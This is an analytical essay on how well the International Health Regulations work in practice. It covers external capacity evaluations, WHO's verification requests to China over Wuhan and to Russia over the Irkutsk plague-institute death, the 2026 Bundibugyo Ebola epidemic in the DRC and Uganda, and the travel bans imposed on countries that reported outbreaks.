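Participation in JEEs is uneven across regions and income groups. Of the 103 countries with published reports in October 2022, 44 were in Africa and two in the Americas. At least three of the five most populous countries in the Americas (the United States, Brazil, Mexico, Colombia and Argentina) therefore had no published JEE then. However, some countries in the region invite outside experts to carry out a similar review using the SPAR form. Razavi and colleagues also found low take-up among high-income countries generally.

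Poor countries have more to gain from a JEE. The evaluation produces a list of priorities that a government can turn into a budgeted plan, and donors can use the published gaps to decide what to fund. American support seems to have helped a lot. Of the 50 countries in the US government's formal health security partnerships, 17 completed a JEE in 2023, up from three in 2022, according to the White House's *2024 GHS Progress Report* (2024). The end of pandemic disruption probably explains some of the increase. Rich countries get less in return for the embarrassment of a low score, although the United States hosted a JEE in September 2024.

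Voluntary review tends to reach countries that want help and can miss capable states that would rather not be examined. The same selection would arise if AI developers could choose whether to admit outside evaluators.

The JEE system also depends on a few governments for its experts and money. Finland, Germany and the US CDC helped pay for the early missions. As of 2024, American experts had supported nearly half of all JEEs, according to WHO's *United States of America*, but the United States has since left WHO.

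WHO has also tried having governments review each other. Its Director-General proposed the Universal Health and Preparedness Review in November 2020, modelling it on a procedure in which members of the United Nations Human Rights Council question one another about their records. In this voluntary review, a country prepares a national report with senior politicians involved, and other member states then comment on it. The Central African Republic held the first pilot in 2021, and later pilots included Portugal and Thailand. The review may get the attention of a president or finance minister who would not read a JEE report. But diplomats are no more able than visiting experts to discover that a laboratory does not work, and they may go easy on a country that will later review their own.

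### Whether the scores predict anything

The difference between a government's self-assessment and its JEE score is not necessarily the government's exaggeration. Razavi and colleagues write that JEE results "may be seen as the gold standard measurement", but Bishowkarma and colleagues reply, in effect, that no gold standard exists, because JEE scores vary with the make-up and expertise of the visiting team. Early teams also needed extra guidance on how to interpret some of the questions.

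External scores can be too low. The external evaluators start from the country's own documents, and Bell and colleagues warn that an incomplete self-assessment can keep them from recognising capacities that exist. A poorly funded ministry with good field staff but bad records could be underrated for this reason.

Still, the external score deserves more weight because someone outside the government has questioned the answers and looked at some of the evidence. In the 2015 missions, simply checking whether a plan or committee existed revealed a lot. But evaluators can't tell from a week of meetings and an airport visit how well a health system will cope with a crisis. The obvious test is whether countries with higher scores did better when a crisis came.

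COVID-19 tested these self-assessments, and the first results seemed implausible. In *What States Say They Can Do and COVID-19 Status at Six Months*, Wijesekara, Herath and colleagues found that countries with higher SPAR scores had more recorded cases and deaths per 100,000 people. Taken at face value, this would mean that preparedness made outcomes worse.

There are good reasons not to take this correlation at face value. Countries with high scores tend to be richer and have older populations, and COVID-19 was far deadlier for old people. These countries also tested more people and registered deaths more completely, so better counting explains some of their higher reported numbers. Ledesma and colleagues (2024), whom Bishowkarma and colleagues cite, link pandemic preparedness to more complete data on infections and deaths. Six months into the pandemic, the virus had also not yet hit every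 country hard. When Wijesekara and colleagues looked within individual WHO regions, where countries are more alike, the correlation held in only a few.

These objections refute the idea that preparedness did harm, but they do not show that it helped. Bishowkarma and colleagues report that several later studies, including a 2022 *Lancet* analysis of 177 countries, found no clear association between preparedness scores and COVID-19 outcomes. The Global Health Security Index, a ranking that uses JEE measures, predicted outcomes no better, and many countries near the top struggled to control the virus. So the JEE's use of outside experts gave it no evident advantage over the SPAR as a predictor.

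Results for smaller outbreaks are more encouraging. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites a study covering 2010 to 2016 in which a 10 percent rise in core capacity scores was associated with 14 to 20 percent fewer infectious disease events that crossed borders. Better surveillance should detect more of these events, so the lower count is hard to attribute to reporting. Wealth could explain it, though, since richer countries have both higher scores and better sanitation. The scores also came from the old questionnaire, on which governments overrated themselves most.

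Both results may be right. A trained field team and a working laboratory can stop a cholera or measles outbreak. In a pandemic, a country's results also depend on when its leaders act and whether people cooperate, and Razavi and colleagues point out that the scores do not capture political engagement. They add that governments can expand their capacity quickly once an emergency begins, which makes last year's score a poor guide to this year's response. The more relevant outcome for the IHR is how soon a country finds an outbreak and tells others, and deaths from COVID-19 measure that only very indirectly.

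## Two requests for information: Wuhan in 2020 and Irkutsk in 2026

Capacity scores don't show whether a government will report an outbreak that embarrasses it. Better evidence comes from cases where WHO heard of a possible outbreak from another source and asked the government about it. WHO calls this a verification request, and Article 10 gives the government 24 hours to send a first reply.

WHO sent China a request for information on 1 January 2020 about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan that proved to be the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. It sent Russia a request on 3 October 2026, after a young employee of a plague research institute in Siberia died of pneumonia. No known outbreak followed her death.

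### Wuhan: the request and the reply

WHO and Chinese scientists later identified 174 people in Wuhan who fell ill with COVID-19 in December 2019, the earliest on 8 December. Doctors recognised only a few of these cases at the time. On 27 December a Wuhan hospital told its district disease control centre about several patients with pneumonia of unknown cause. Around the same date, a commercial laboratory found a new coronavirus in a sample from another patient. On 30 December the Wuhan Municipal Health Commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about the cases, and copies appeared online within hours. That evening Wuhan doctors shared a laboratory report naming the SARS coronavirus. One of them, Li Wenliang, warned former classmates in a private chat group, and on 3 January the police reprimanded him for it.

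On 31 December the commission published a bulletin. It covered 27 cases, seven of them severe, with a seafood market as the common exposure, according to *Pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan city, China*, a summary by Ireland's disease surveillance centre (HPSC). WHO's office in Beijing found the bulletin on the commission's website. The same day, WHO's monitoring staff saw a post about the cluster on ProMED, an infectious disease alert service, and Taiwan's health authorities wrote to WHO with questions. China's government had not yet reported the cluster to WHO.

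WHO was unclear about this at first. In its first public notice, on 5 January, it wrote that its Beijing office "was informed" of the cases on 31 December, which many readers took to mean that China had informed the office. WHO clarified the sequence in a chronology published about six months later.

WHO sent its request on 1 January and repeated it on 2 January. China answered on 3 January and reported 44 patients, 11 of them severely ill. China took about two days to answer instead of one, over a public holiday.

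The case that China missed the separate deadline for its first notification is weaker. The National Health Commission, China's health ministry, knew of the cluster by 31 December, when it sent a team to Wuhan. A cluster of severe pneumonia with an unknown cause gives at least two "yes" answers under the decision instrument, so China had to notify. But the time allowed for assessing and notifying would have run out only on about 3 January.

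### Wuhan: the genome and the question of contagion

The case is much stronger on the duty to keep WHO informed after the first report. In January 2020, WHO most needed to know what was making people ill and whether it was spreading between them.

Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome in the first days of January, according to a June 2020 Associated Press report based on internal documents and recordings of WHO meetings. On 3 January the National Health Commission barred laboratories from publishing anything about the virus without permission. On 9 January, as HPSC notes, China's official press agency confirmed that a new coronavirus had caused 15 of the Wuhan cases. On 11 January a Shanghai team led by Zhang Yongzhen released the genome through a colleague in Australia without official clearance. The government then shared its own sequences with WHO, and the authorities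 closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification".

Other countries needed the genome to design a test, and until they had it they could do little to find cases. By 13 January WHO had posted a test protocol from German researchers, and Thailand had confirmed the first case outside China. The delay of about a week was short compared with the one over SARS, but this virus was spreading fast enough for a week to matter.

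China took longer to acknowledge that the virus passed between people. In early January its authorities reported no documented transmission of this kind. On 14 January WHO repeated in a social media post that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence" of it, although a WHO expert told reporters that day that limited transmission was possible. The same day, according to documents the Associated Press obtained, China's health minister told provincial officials in a closed teleconference that the situation was severe and that clusters of cases suggested human-to-human transmission. The official count of confirmed cases in Wuhan stayed at 41 from 11 to 16 January. On 20 January Zhong Nanshan, a respiratory physician who headed a government expert team, said on state television that the virus was spreading between people. The government sealed off Wuhan on 23 January.

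The early statements may have been literally true, since investigators who look mainly for patients with a link to a market will find few who caught the disease from a relative or a nurse. But WHO and many governments treated "we have not documented transmission" as a conclusion about the virus, when it only described what the investigation had found. WHO had no data of its own to correct this impression. In one of the recordings, its representative in Beijing complained that officials were giving WHO information "15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster.

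There is no reliable estimate of how much harm the silence caused. Using a model, Lai and colleagues (2020) estimated that China would have had 66 percent fewer cases by the end of February if it had imposed its restrictions a week earlier, and 95 percent fewer if it had done so three weeks earlier. But earlier disclosure would not necessarily have led to earlier restrictions. By late January, many governments had the genome, knew the virus was contagious and had seen Wuhan quarantined, yet they still did little in February.

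### What the inquiries concluded and what China says

The Health Assembly called for a review in May 2020, and WHO's Director-General set up two inquiries. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, chaired by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, examined the whole international response. A review committee of experts examined how the IHR had worked during the pandemic.

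The Independent Panel credited doctors in Wuhan with spotting the unusual cluster quickly. In its interim report of January 2021, it found that local and national authorities in China could have applied public health measures more forcefully in January 2020. It also criticised WHO, saying that the Director-General could have declared an international emergency on 22 January 2020 instead of 30 January, and that WHO could have warned countries sooner to assume the virus was contagious. It blamed much of the delay on the IHR, which it thought held WHO back more than they helped it act fast. It proposed giving WHO new powers to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators to any country at short notice.

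The review committee considered most of the IHR well designed and put more of the blame than the Panel did on states that had not carried them out, especially on preparedness. The two views are compatible. China could have sent WHO its laboratory results under the existing text, as the committee's view implies, but the Panel was also right that WHO had no other way to get them when China held them back.

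Neither inquiry ruled on whether China had broken the IHR. That was not their task, and no other body has ruled on it either.

China's government maintains that it met its obligations. In a June 2020 white paper, *Fighting COVID-19: China in Action*, it described its conduct as open, transparent and responsible. It said it had updated WHO regularly from 3 January, identified the virus within days, shared the genome and told the public about human-to-human transmission once its experts were sure. Most of these dates are correct, and some of the delay reflected scientific uncertainty about a new disease. But the white paper does not explain why laboratories needed permission to publish a genome they already had. The minister's teleconference is also hard to reconcile with the message the outside world was getting that day.

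### Irkutsk: what Russia reported

The Irkutsk Anti-Plague Research Institute of Siberia and the Far East was founded about a century ago in a region where wild animals carry plague. A 28-year-old employee entered hospital with severe pneumonia on 29 September 2026 and died on 2 October. According to WHO's notice *Pneumonia of undetermined etiology* (2026), media reports that day attributed her death to pneumonic plague, supposedly caught at work. Pneumonic plague infects the lungs and can spread from person to person.

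There was some reason to take the reports seriously. Young (2026), in *Russia says lab worker didn’t die of plague*, found that a researcher with the dead woman's surname and first initial had co-authored work at the institute on the plague bacterium earlier that year. The authorities also isolated about 200 of the dead woman's contacts, but that proves little, because a health service that suspects plague should isolate contacts before the test results are in.

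WHO asked Russia about the death on 3 October, the day after it saw the reports. News outlets disagree about when Russia replied, but every date they give is past the 24-hour limit. ABC News' *WHO officials say unclear how Russia plague lab worker died* (2026) gives Monday 5 October, while Cullinan's *WHO Asks Russia For More Information About Death Of Plague Unit Employee* (2026) gives Wednesday and puts the delay at more than three days. The best-supported date is Tuesday 6 October, about three days after the request. Hürriyet Daily News' *WHO chief urges transparency amid Russia plague reports* gives that date, as does a post by WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, quoted in Xinhua's *Russia lifts preventive measures in Irkutsk after pneumonia death* (2026). Silvio Ciobanu, an IHR specialist at WHO, told reporters that the rules are "very explicit" about the first response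 and that a state may then take a little longer to collect further details.

Russia's first reply was short. It stated that the Irkutsk region had recently had no case of plague and that about 200 contacts were in quarantine. WHO went back with more questions, and by 10 October Russia had added the following, according to WHO:

- The dead woman and all her contacts had tested negative for the high-threat pathogens that laboratories looked for.
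- None of the contacts had developed symptoms.
- No other case of severe pneumonia had a link to hers.
- No biosecurity incident had occurred at the institute.

Russia's consumer health agency, Rospotrebnadzor, also announced that it had notified WHO of the case in compliance with the IHR. WHO says it learned of the death from the media and that Russia confirmed it when asked. Both accounts can be accurate if the agency counts its answer as a notification. Whether Russia had to report the death unprompted is debatable. The decision instrument requires notification after two "yes" answers. A death from an unknown cause at a plague institute is certainly unusual, which is one. The second depends on whether a single case with no known spread is serious or likely to provoke travel restrictions, and a government could honestly have answered no. Once WHO asks about an event, however, a government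 must reply within 24 hours regardless of how it answers those questions.

### Irkutsk: what remained unexplained

No one has shown that the woman had plague. WHO registered no case, and the evidence on contagion is reassuring. Pneumonic plague usually makes people ill within a few days, so an infected contact should have had symptoms well before 10 October. WHO found no evidence of continuing transmission, though it relied on information from Russia.

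WHO still did not know what had killed the woman. On 7 October Maria Van Kerkhove, its director of epidemic management, said the missing information included which tests laboratories had run and which pathogens they had looked for. She wanted to know how the woman had died if it was not from plague. Asked about an accident in the laboratory, she answered, "I know what you know from the media." Tedros said that WHO could not fully assess the risk, although it had already put the provisional risk at moderate to low for the Irkutsk region and very low for Europe. Three days later WHO still called the lack of a confirmed diagnosis a key uncertainty. It wanted more clinical and laboratory information to be more confident in its assessment, as ABC News' *Mystery surrounds young worker's death at Russia lab studying severe diseases* (2026) reports.

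Official statements in Russia did not supply the missing information. The regional governor told the public that the employee had died of community-acquired pneumonia, according to Meduza's *Siberian governor announces ‘all-clear’ following death of Russian plague research institute employee* (2026). That term means only that a patient caught pneumonia outside a hospital, and many microbes can cause it. The health authorities stressed the number of tests they had done, nearly 5,000 at first and later more than 5,500. Tests on healthy contacts can show whether anyone else is infected, but not what caused the employee's death.

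An innocent explanation is quite possible. The Straits Times' *WHO unsure what caused pneumonia that killed plague-lab worker in Russia* (2026) notes that doctors often cannot determine what caused an individual case of pneumonia. Russia also reported that the worker had received the appropriate vaccinations and that laboratory tests on her had found none of the microbes she worked with. If all this is right, Russia may have told WHO everything it knew about the cause of death, and no reply could have satisfied WHO.

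Russia nevertheless made its own account harder to believe. Pro-government outlets deleted their reports of plague almost immediately, as Meduza's *A 28-year-old plague researcher died in Russia* (2026) describes, and national state media largely avoided the subject. One local outlet reported that security service agents had escorted the ambulances carrying contacts. None of this is evidence of plague, because a government would keep the story off the news whether it wanted to prevent panic over a false rumour or hide a laboratory accident. Outsiders have trouble telling which motive is at work.

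The reports of a second patient show how unreliable information spreads when official information is lacking. On 7 October Tedros asked Russia about media reports that another employee had pneumonia of undetermined cause. Two days later, *Suspected Cases of Pneumonia in Russia* (Patnaik, 2026) reported two deaths. WHO then told the Associated Press that its information about the second case came from two tabloids, one British and one Serbian, which cited unspecified reports in Russia. Russia denies that there was a second case. No source with direct knowledge has confirmed one, so the reliable count is one death and no other confirmed cases. WHO was right to ask, since the reports of the first death also began in the media, but its official question made the tabloid story seem more credible.

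### What a request can and cannot obtain

Both requests produced useful official answers within days. China's answer gave WHO the first case count it could use to alert other governments, which it did on 5 January. In Russia's case, WHO could not assess the risk on 7 October, but Russia's replies and the follow-up enabled it to conclude on 10 October that there was no sign of continuing spread. AsiaOne's *UN health agency wants more details from Russia* (2026) quotes Van Kerkhove as saying of Russia, "In fairness, they have responded."

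In both cases WHO also had to accept what the government chose to send. It could not enter the Wuhan hospitals, and its staff first visited the city on 20 January, almost three weeks after the request. It could not take samples from patients in Wuhan or from the dead woman in Irkutsk, and no independent laboratory is known to have tested her. WHO offered Russia technical help with plague and laboratory safety, which Russia was free to decline. It could not compel either state to answer follow-up questions. It could apply pressure only by saying publicly that it lacked information, which Tedros did within a day of Russia's first reply. In January 2020 WHO had mostly praised China in public while its staff complained in private. WHO's bluntness in 2026 may have helped draw out the later details, but Russia might have sent them anyway.

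Other states can press harder than WHO. The US State Department formally complained to Russia and officially requested more information, according to ABC News' *US issues formal complaint to Russia over response to suspected death* (2026), and President Trump planned to raise it with President Putin. On 7 October, Trump said that Russia was sharing "a little bit" with American officials. This kind of pressure depends on whether a powerful state cares about the outbreak.

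Set beside other requests, neither delay is extreme:

| Event | WHO's request | First reply | Substance of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory illness in Veracruz, Mexico | 11 April 2009 | 12 April 2009 | Outbreak confirmed |
| Pneumonia in Wuhan | 1 January 2020 | 3 January 2020 | 44 cases, cause unknown |
| Pneumonia in children, northern China | 22 November 2023 | 23 November 2023 | No new pathogen |
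| Death in Irkutsk | 3 October 2026 | 6 October 2026 | No plague, about 200 contacts in quarantine |

The 2023 request is a useful comparison because WHO sent it to the same government as the Wuhan request. *Increase in respiratory disease among children in mainland China, winter 2023* recounts that Chinese officials announced a rise in respiratory disease at a press conference on 13 November. A week later, reports of "undiagnosed pneumonia" and overwhelmed children's hospitals spread abroad through ProMED. Fortune (2023) included one expert's suggestion that a common bacterium, *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, might be responsible. WHO asked China for details, and a day later it published China's answer that doctors had found no unusual or new pathogen, according to The Quint's *No Unusual Virus Behind Surge in Cases*.

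Russia has also answered well. In early 2025, after reports of patients in and around Moscow coughing up blood, WHO asked for data, and Russia supplied a laboratory-confirmed diagnosis for all five cases, again *Mycoplasma*. In comments published by China Daily (2025), a WHO official praised the country's surveillance as reliable.

Governments seem to answer WHO quickly and fully when the answer is reassuring. This explains the cases more simply than the idea that China learned from 2020 and Russia had something to hide in 2026. In 2023 and 2025, officials had a familiar, reassuring diagnosis, so telling WHO did them no harm. In Wuhan they had a frightening one, and in Irkutsk officials said they had none. Prompt replies to easy questions are therefore poor evidence of how a state will behave in a hard case. A government quickly volunteering bad news would be stronger evidence.

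### How often states report first

Several countries have reported new viruses or variants to WHO. In April 2009 the United States reported the first human infections with a new H1N1 influenza virus three days after its laboratory identified the first of them. On 31 March 2013 China notified WHO of three people infected with H7N9, a bird flu virus not previously found in humans, and its scientists released the genome sequences the same day. In February 2021 Russia notified WHO that seven poultry workers had caught H5N8, another bird flu virus new to humans, although their samples dated from December. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, within days of finding it.

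The three influenza reports all fell under a rule that requires a state to notify even a single case of a new human influenza subtype, so officials had very little to weigh. Laboratories had also identified the virus in these cases. The pneumonia in Wuhan and the death in Irkutsk fell under the general questions, which require judgement. The comparison rests on a few prompt reports out of many outbreaks and cannot prove much, but it suggests that China and Russia, whatever their habits of secrecy, are more likely to report on time when the rule leaves no room for argument.

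WHO often first hears of an event from someone other than the government concerned. For years it estimated that more than 60 percent of initial outbreak reports came from unofficial sources, such as news media. That estimate is more than a decade old, and the share today may differ. The share is also a poor measure of concealment, because a reporter can publish a rumour in an hour, while a ministry must first assess the event, so an honest government will often report second. WHO learned of both the Wuhan and Irkutsk events from public sources, but this is not a sign of bad faith.

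Most of the delay in reporting an outbreak seems to occur before a government has anything to report. *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan and colleagues, 2010) covers 281 outbreaks that WHO had verified. The median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from about 30 days in 1996 to about 14 in 2009, and the time to the first public communication fell from 40 days to 19. The improvement began before the revised IHR took effect in 2007, so better communications probably explain part of it. Bochner and colleagues (2023) studied 41 more recent events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Health workers detected 54 percent of them within the target of a week from their start, and reported 71 percent to the responsible public health authority within the target of a day from detection. Those reports went to domestic authorities, not to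 WHO, and the five governments had agreed to the study, so the figures are probably better than average.

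## Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 2026

In 2026 an epidemic of Ebola disease spread through the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), probably for about two months, before any laboratory identified it. The government announced it within a day of its identification. By 17 November WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths in eight provinces by 2 December, when the virus was still spreading in 44 health zones, the districts of the country's health service.

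Several related viruses cause Ebola disease. Most of the large epidemics in Africa have come from the Zaire species, which the licensed vaccine and antibody treatments target. The 2026 epidemic comes from Bundibugyo virus, which has no approved vaccine or specific treatment. Scientists first identified it in western Uganda in 2007, and it caused a smaller outbreak in the DRC in 2012.

### From the first known patient to an international emergency

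*Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) reconstructs the early weeks from official documents. The first known patient was a health worker in or near Bunia, the capital of Ituri province, whose symptoms began on 24 April. After a death in Bunia, the body went back to Mongbwalu, a populous mining area. The health minister blamed the body's return for the outbreak's escalation, according to Michigan Public's *WHO chief concerned over 'scale and speed' of Ebola outbreak* (2026). Bodies of Ebola victims are highly infectious, and funerals often spread the disease.

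On 5 May WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu. About 50 people had died, including four health workers within four days. Akem and Oben date a community alert on social media to the same day and an official provincial alert to 8 May. The first tests were negative for Zaire Ebola, malaria, cholera, plague and several other diseases. On 14 May the national biomedical research institute (INRB) in Kinshasa found an ebolavirus other than Zaire in eight of 13 samples. Sequencing identified it as Bundibugyo on 15 May, and the health ministry declared an outbreak that day. By then the ministry had recorded 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. WHO's Director-General declared a PHEIC on 17 May, two days before the emergency committee first met.

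A positive test came 20 days after the first known symptoms, and a public declaration followed one day later. These dates give a detection gap of about three weeks, although WHO spoke at the time of a "critical four-week detection gap".

| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases in the DRC | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May | 8 | 4 |
| 27 May | 125 | 17 |
| 30 July | 3,605 | 1,587 |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 |
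| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 |

The May figures are far too low because laboratories could test so few people. Modelling by Imperial College London, cited by Akem and Oben, suggests that 400 to 800 people had caught the virus by 17 May. By the end of July the outbreak was the largest Ebola outbreak recorded in the DRC. ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) ranks it second in the world by confirmed cases.

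### When the epidemic began

On 10 August, WHO's regional director for Africa, Mohamed Yakub Janabi, told reporters that genetic sequencing dated the start of the outbreak to February, as Boston 25 News reported. The published analyses are less definite. Viruses accumulate mutations at a roughly steady rate, so researchers can compare samples from different patients to estimate when their viruses last shared an ancestor. An analysis led by INRB, which started from 139 genomes, dates that ancestor to 8 or 15 March, depending on the model, with a plausible range from early February into April.

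Pačes and Liegertová (2026), in *Ebolaviruses, transmission and Bundibugyo*, checked Janabi's statement against this work and concluded that a February start is credible, though no one has observed it or dated it precisely. The true start could well be earlier than the common ancestor, since the first few patients may have infected people whose viruses nobody sampled. A US CDC model is also consistent with a jump from animals in mid-to-late February. The outbreak probably began with a new infection from an animal rather than unnoticed spread between people since 2012, because a study of 22 patients' samples found the virus genetically distinct from the earlier outbreak strains (Reuters, *New transmission from animals likely caused Congo-Uganda Ebola outbreak, study says*, 2026).

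The best estimate is therefore two months of undetected spread, though three is possible. The INRB analysis also estimates that cases doubled about every 12 days, with a range of roughly 7 to 17. If cases doubled every 12 days from the start, the epidemic more than tripled in size in the 20 days between the first known symptoms and the first positive test.

### Why it took so long

*Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026) points out that the standard Ebola test at Bunia's public health laboratory can't detect Bundibugyo virus. When the first samples came back negative, local authorities assumed they were not dealing with Ebola. According to paNOW, only two laboratories in the country could test for Bundibugyo virus. One was in Kinshasa, more than 1,000 kilometres away over very poor roads, and the other was in Goma, which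 the M23 rebel group controls.

This weakness had been known for almost two decades. *Whole-Genome Sequencing for High-Consequence Emerging RNA Viruses* recounts that in Uganda in 2007, sensitive tests for the known ebolaviruses also came back negative at first, and a broader test eventually found a new one, Bundibugyo. But Bundibugyo had caused only two outbreaks before 2026, so there was little demand for a dedicated test. WHO approved the first one for emergency use on 2 July 2026, seven weeks after the DRC declared its outbreak.

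The problem of distance from Kinshasa turned out to be fixable. In May, the Ituri laboratory received 73 samples on a single day and analysed three of them. By late August, ten laboratories in the affected provinces could together run more than 2,000 tests a day. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières argues in *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) that trained staff, sample transport and quick results matter just as much as buying tests.

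The wrong test directly explains only part of the delay, since the alert of 5 May came nine days before the positive result. Before the alert, people were dying and no alarm had reached WHO. Early Bundibugyo disease causes fever, weakness and vomiting, and Janabi said that doctors had mistaken some of the first cases for malaria or typhoid. Clinics in Ituri see those diseases constantly, so this was a reasonable guess for any one patient, but it became less reasonable as deaths accumulated and health workers fell ill.

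Armed conflict made such patterns harder to see. About a million displaced people live in Ituri, and WHO (2026) lists crowded camps, mining settlements and poor access to health care among the obstacles to early detection. No one has measured how long the conflict delayed detection. According to Insurance Journal, health experts warned in May that cuts in foreign aid could weaken surveillance in fragile regions, but nobody has shown that the cuts delayed the discovery of this outbreak. Jean-Jacques Muyembe, a virologist at INRB, said that "our surveillance system didn't work."

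### What evaluators had found in 2023

Outside experts had examined the country's health system in October 2023, less than three years earlier. WHO's *Joint external evaluation of the main capacities of the International Health Regulations* reports their findings, and GHS Index's *Congo (Democratic Republic)* (2026) quotes many of them. The experts found that the DRC had a well-defined reporting system that everyone involved knew, and a national centre for receiving and analysing alerts. They also found that INRB could test for Ebola and related viruses, but that quality management was poorly developed and inconsistent across the laboratory service.

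On the GHS Index's scale of 0 to 100, the DRC scores 0 on whether it has an accredited national reference laboratory and 50 for its emergency testing plan. The plan lost marks because it does not cover new pathogens.

The events of 2026 matched the laboratory findings fairly well. INRB found the virus on the day it analysed the samples, and the problems were in the provinces. The praise for surveillance proved less accurate, because a reporting system that everyone knew produced no effective alert until about 50 people had died.

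A close reader of these findings could have predicted slow testing outside Kinshasa, but not that Bunia's Ebola test would miss Bundibugyo, an ebolavirus already known to occur in the country. The criticism of the testing plan doesn't cover this failure either, because Bundibugyo was not new and the plan did cover Ebola. A JEE or SPAR gives laboratories a single grade for the whole country, which would have hidden the difference between Kinshasa and Bunia. A practical exercise might have exposed it, for example by asking the Bunia laboratory to identify a safe sample containing Bundibugyo's genetic material.

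### Four earlier clusters

Bhadelia and colleagues run BEACON, an open-access programme at Boston University that looks for signs of outbreaks in local media and official statements. After the DRC declared the epidemic, they reviewed their own reports and found four possible clusters of viral haemorrhagic fever from the preceding weeks.

| Reported | Place | People affected | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
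| 9 March | Beni, North Kivu, DRC | One suspected Ebola case | Never published |
| 10 March | Kasaï, DRC | One death, several others reportedly ill | Ebola negative, unofficially |
| 30 March | Burundi, near the DRC border | 35 ill, five of whom died | Negative for more than 200 pathogens, sequencing pending |
| 22 April | Eastern Equatoria, South Sudan | Three suspected cases | Negative for Ebola, Marburg and two others |

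Nobody has shown that any of these clusters belonged to the Bundibugyo epidemic, and Bhadelia and colleagues do not claim that they did. Kasaï is a long way from Ituri. Beni is much closer, and early March fits the genetic dating, but without a published result, the match in time and place does not establish a link. The negative tests may not rule out Bundibugyo, because a test for the Zaire species would have missed it. This is less of a concern for Burundi, where investigators tested far more widely.

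The study is a retrospective on a known epidemic and gives no count of such clusters in an ordinary two months, so it can't show that four was unusual. Bhadelia and colleagues write that the region often has undiagnosed clusters and that common diseases generally explain them. WHO's later experience gives some idea of the false alarm rate. Between 18 May and 28 August, it identified 76 Ebola-related signals in 23 countries and territories. Investigation ruled out 70 and confirmed six, even though this was during a huge epidemic, when a suspicion of Ebola was more likely than usual to be right.

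Health authorities also knew about at least some of the clusters already. The DRC's health ministry acknowledged the Beni case on the day BEACON asked about it, and WHO's office in South Sudan announced the cases there. But they did not follow up, though laboratories could have rerun the negative samples with a test for the whole virus family and governments could have published the results. That would have cost far less than treating each cluster as a probable Ebola outbreak, and it would have caught Bundibugyo if it was there.

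### Prompt disclosure, late discovery

Unlike China's government in January 2020, the DRC's made a frightening laboratory result public almost immediately, and there is no sign that it withheld an earlier one.

The DRC's record under the IHR is not perfect, though. Dozens of unexplained deaths, including those of health workers, met the decision instrument's threshold even without a diagnosis. The duty to notify would therefore have applied once national officials had assessed the reports, perhaps several days before 14 May. Akem and Oben's timeline includes the provincial alert but no formal notification to WHO, so it doesn't show whether the DRC met the 24-hour limit. Missing the limit would have done little harm in this case, because WHO had known of the deaths since 5 May.

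The damaging failure was under Article 5, the duty to detect. A state can report everything as soon as it knows and still leave other countries exposed if it finds out two months late. Harsher penalties for concealment would not have helped, because officials had no diagnosis until May. The case fits the managerial view of compliance much better than the enforcement view. Part of the failure was also international, since the DRC was never solely responsible for providing a test for a virus known since 2007.

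### Uganda

Uganda had an outbreak of the same virus and, also without a vaccine, stopped it at 20 cases and two deaths. It declared the outbreak over on 28 July, and WHO and Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, confirmed this a month later.

Uganda didn't recognise its first case immediately either. A man who had travelled from the DRC entered a private hospital in Kampala on 11 May, after more than two weeks of vomiting and diarrhoea, according to Developments Today's *Uganda reports 2026 Bundibugyo virus index case*. He died on 14 May, and a stored sample tested positive the next day. At least two Ugandan health workers later caught the virus. But Uganda identified it four days after his admission, and then traced contacts intensively. By 29 May it was following 436 contacts for nine cases, or 48 per case, while the DRC had listed 21 per case. In early December, the DRC was still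 following up 79 to 84 percent of contacts a week, below WHO's 95 percent target.

Uganda also had a much easier task. Its first nine cases were all in or next to the capital, and it did not have to work in a war zone. Of its first 19 cases, 15 had direct links to the DRC, so health workers usually knew where a chain of infection had started. In the DRC, many patients had no known link to an earlier case. Uganda's experience is good evidence that basic measures can stop this virus when a country finds it in the first few patients, but it can't show how much of the difference between the two countries' outcomes came from early detection and how much from peace and better access to hospitals.

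## Travel bans against countries that reported

When WHO declared the Ebola epidemic an international emergency on 17 May 2026, it advised countries not to close their borders or restrict travel or trade, because such steps "have no basis in science" (as relayed by PAHO, 2026). By 19 May, the United States, Jordan and Bahrain had announced restrictions on travellers from the DRC and Uganda.

Travel bans against countries that report outbreaks weaken the duty to notify. The best-documented case is South Africa's report of a new variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021.

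### Omicron

South Africa told WHO about the variant on 24 November. *Genetic diversity and spread dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 variants present in African populations* dates the earliest South African sample now known to contain it to 8 November, just over two weeks earlier. On 26 November WHO classed the variant as a variant of concern and named it Omicron.

The United Kingdom was the first to ban flights from southern Africa, according to the article *Omicron*, and the United States restricted entry from the region on 26 November. Two days later, 56 countries had travel measures in place. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted 90 countries with bans on South Africa by 13 December, and 78 still had them on 5 January (*Swift air travel recovery in South Africa as restrictions ease*, 2022).

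On 30 November, WHO praised South Africa and Botswana for their speed and openness, and warned that blanket travel bans "will not prevent the international spread" and would burden lives and livelihoods, as Business Standard's *WHO warns against blanket travel bans over Omicron coronavirus variant* reports. The US ban came too late to keep the variant out. *Critical national response in coping with Omicron variant* notes that the first American patient had flown home from South Africa on 22 November, two days before South Africa reported the variant.

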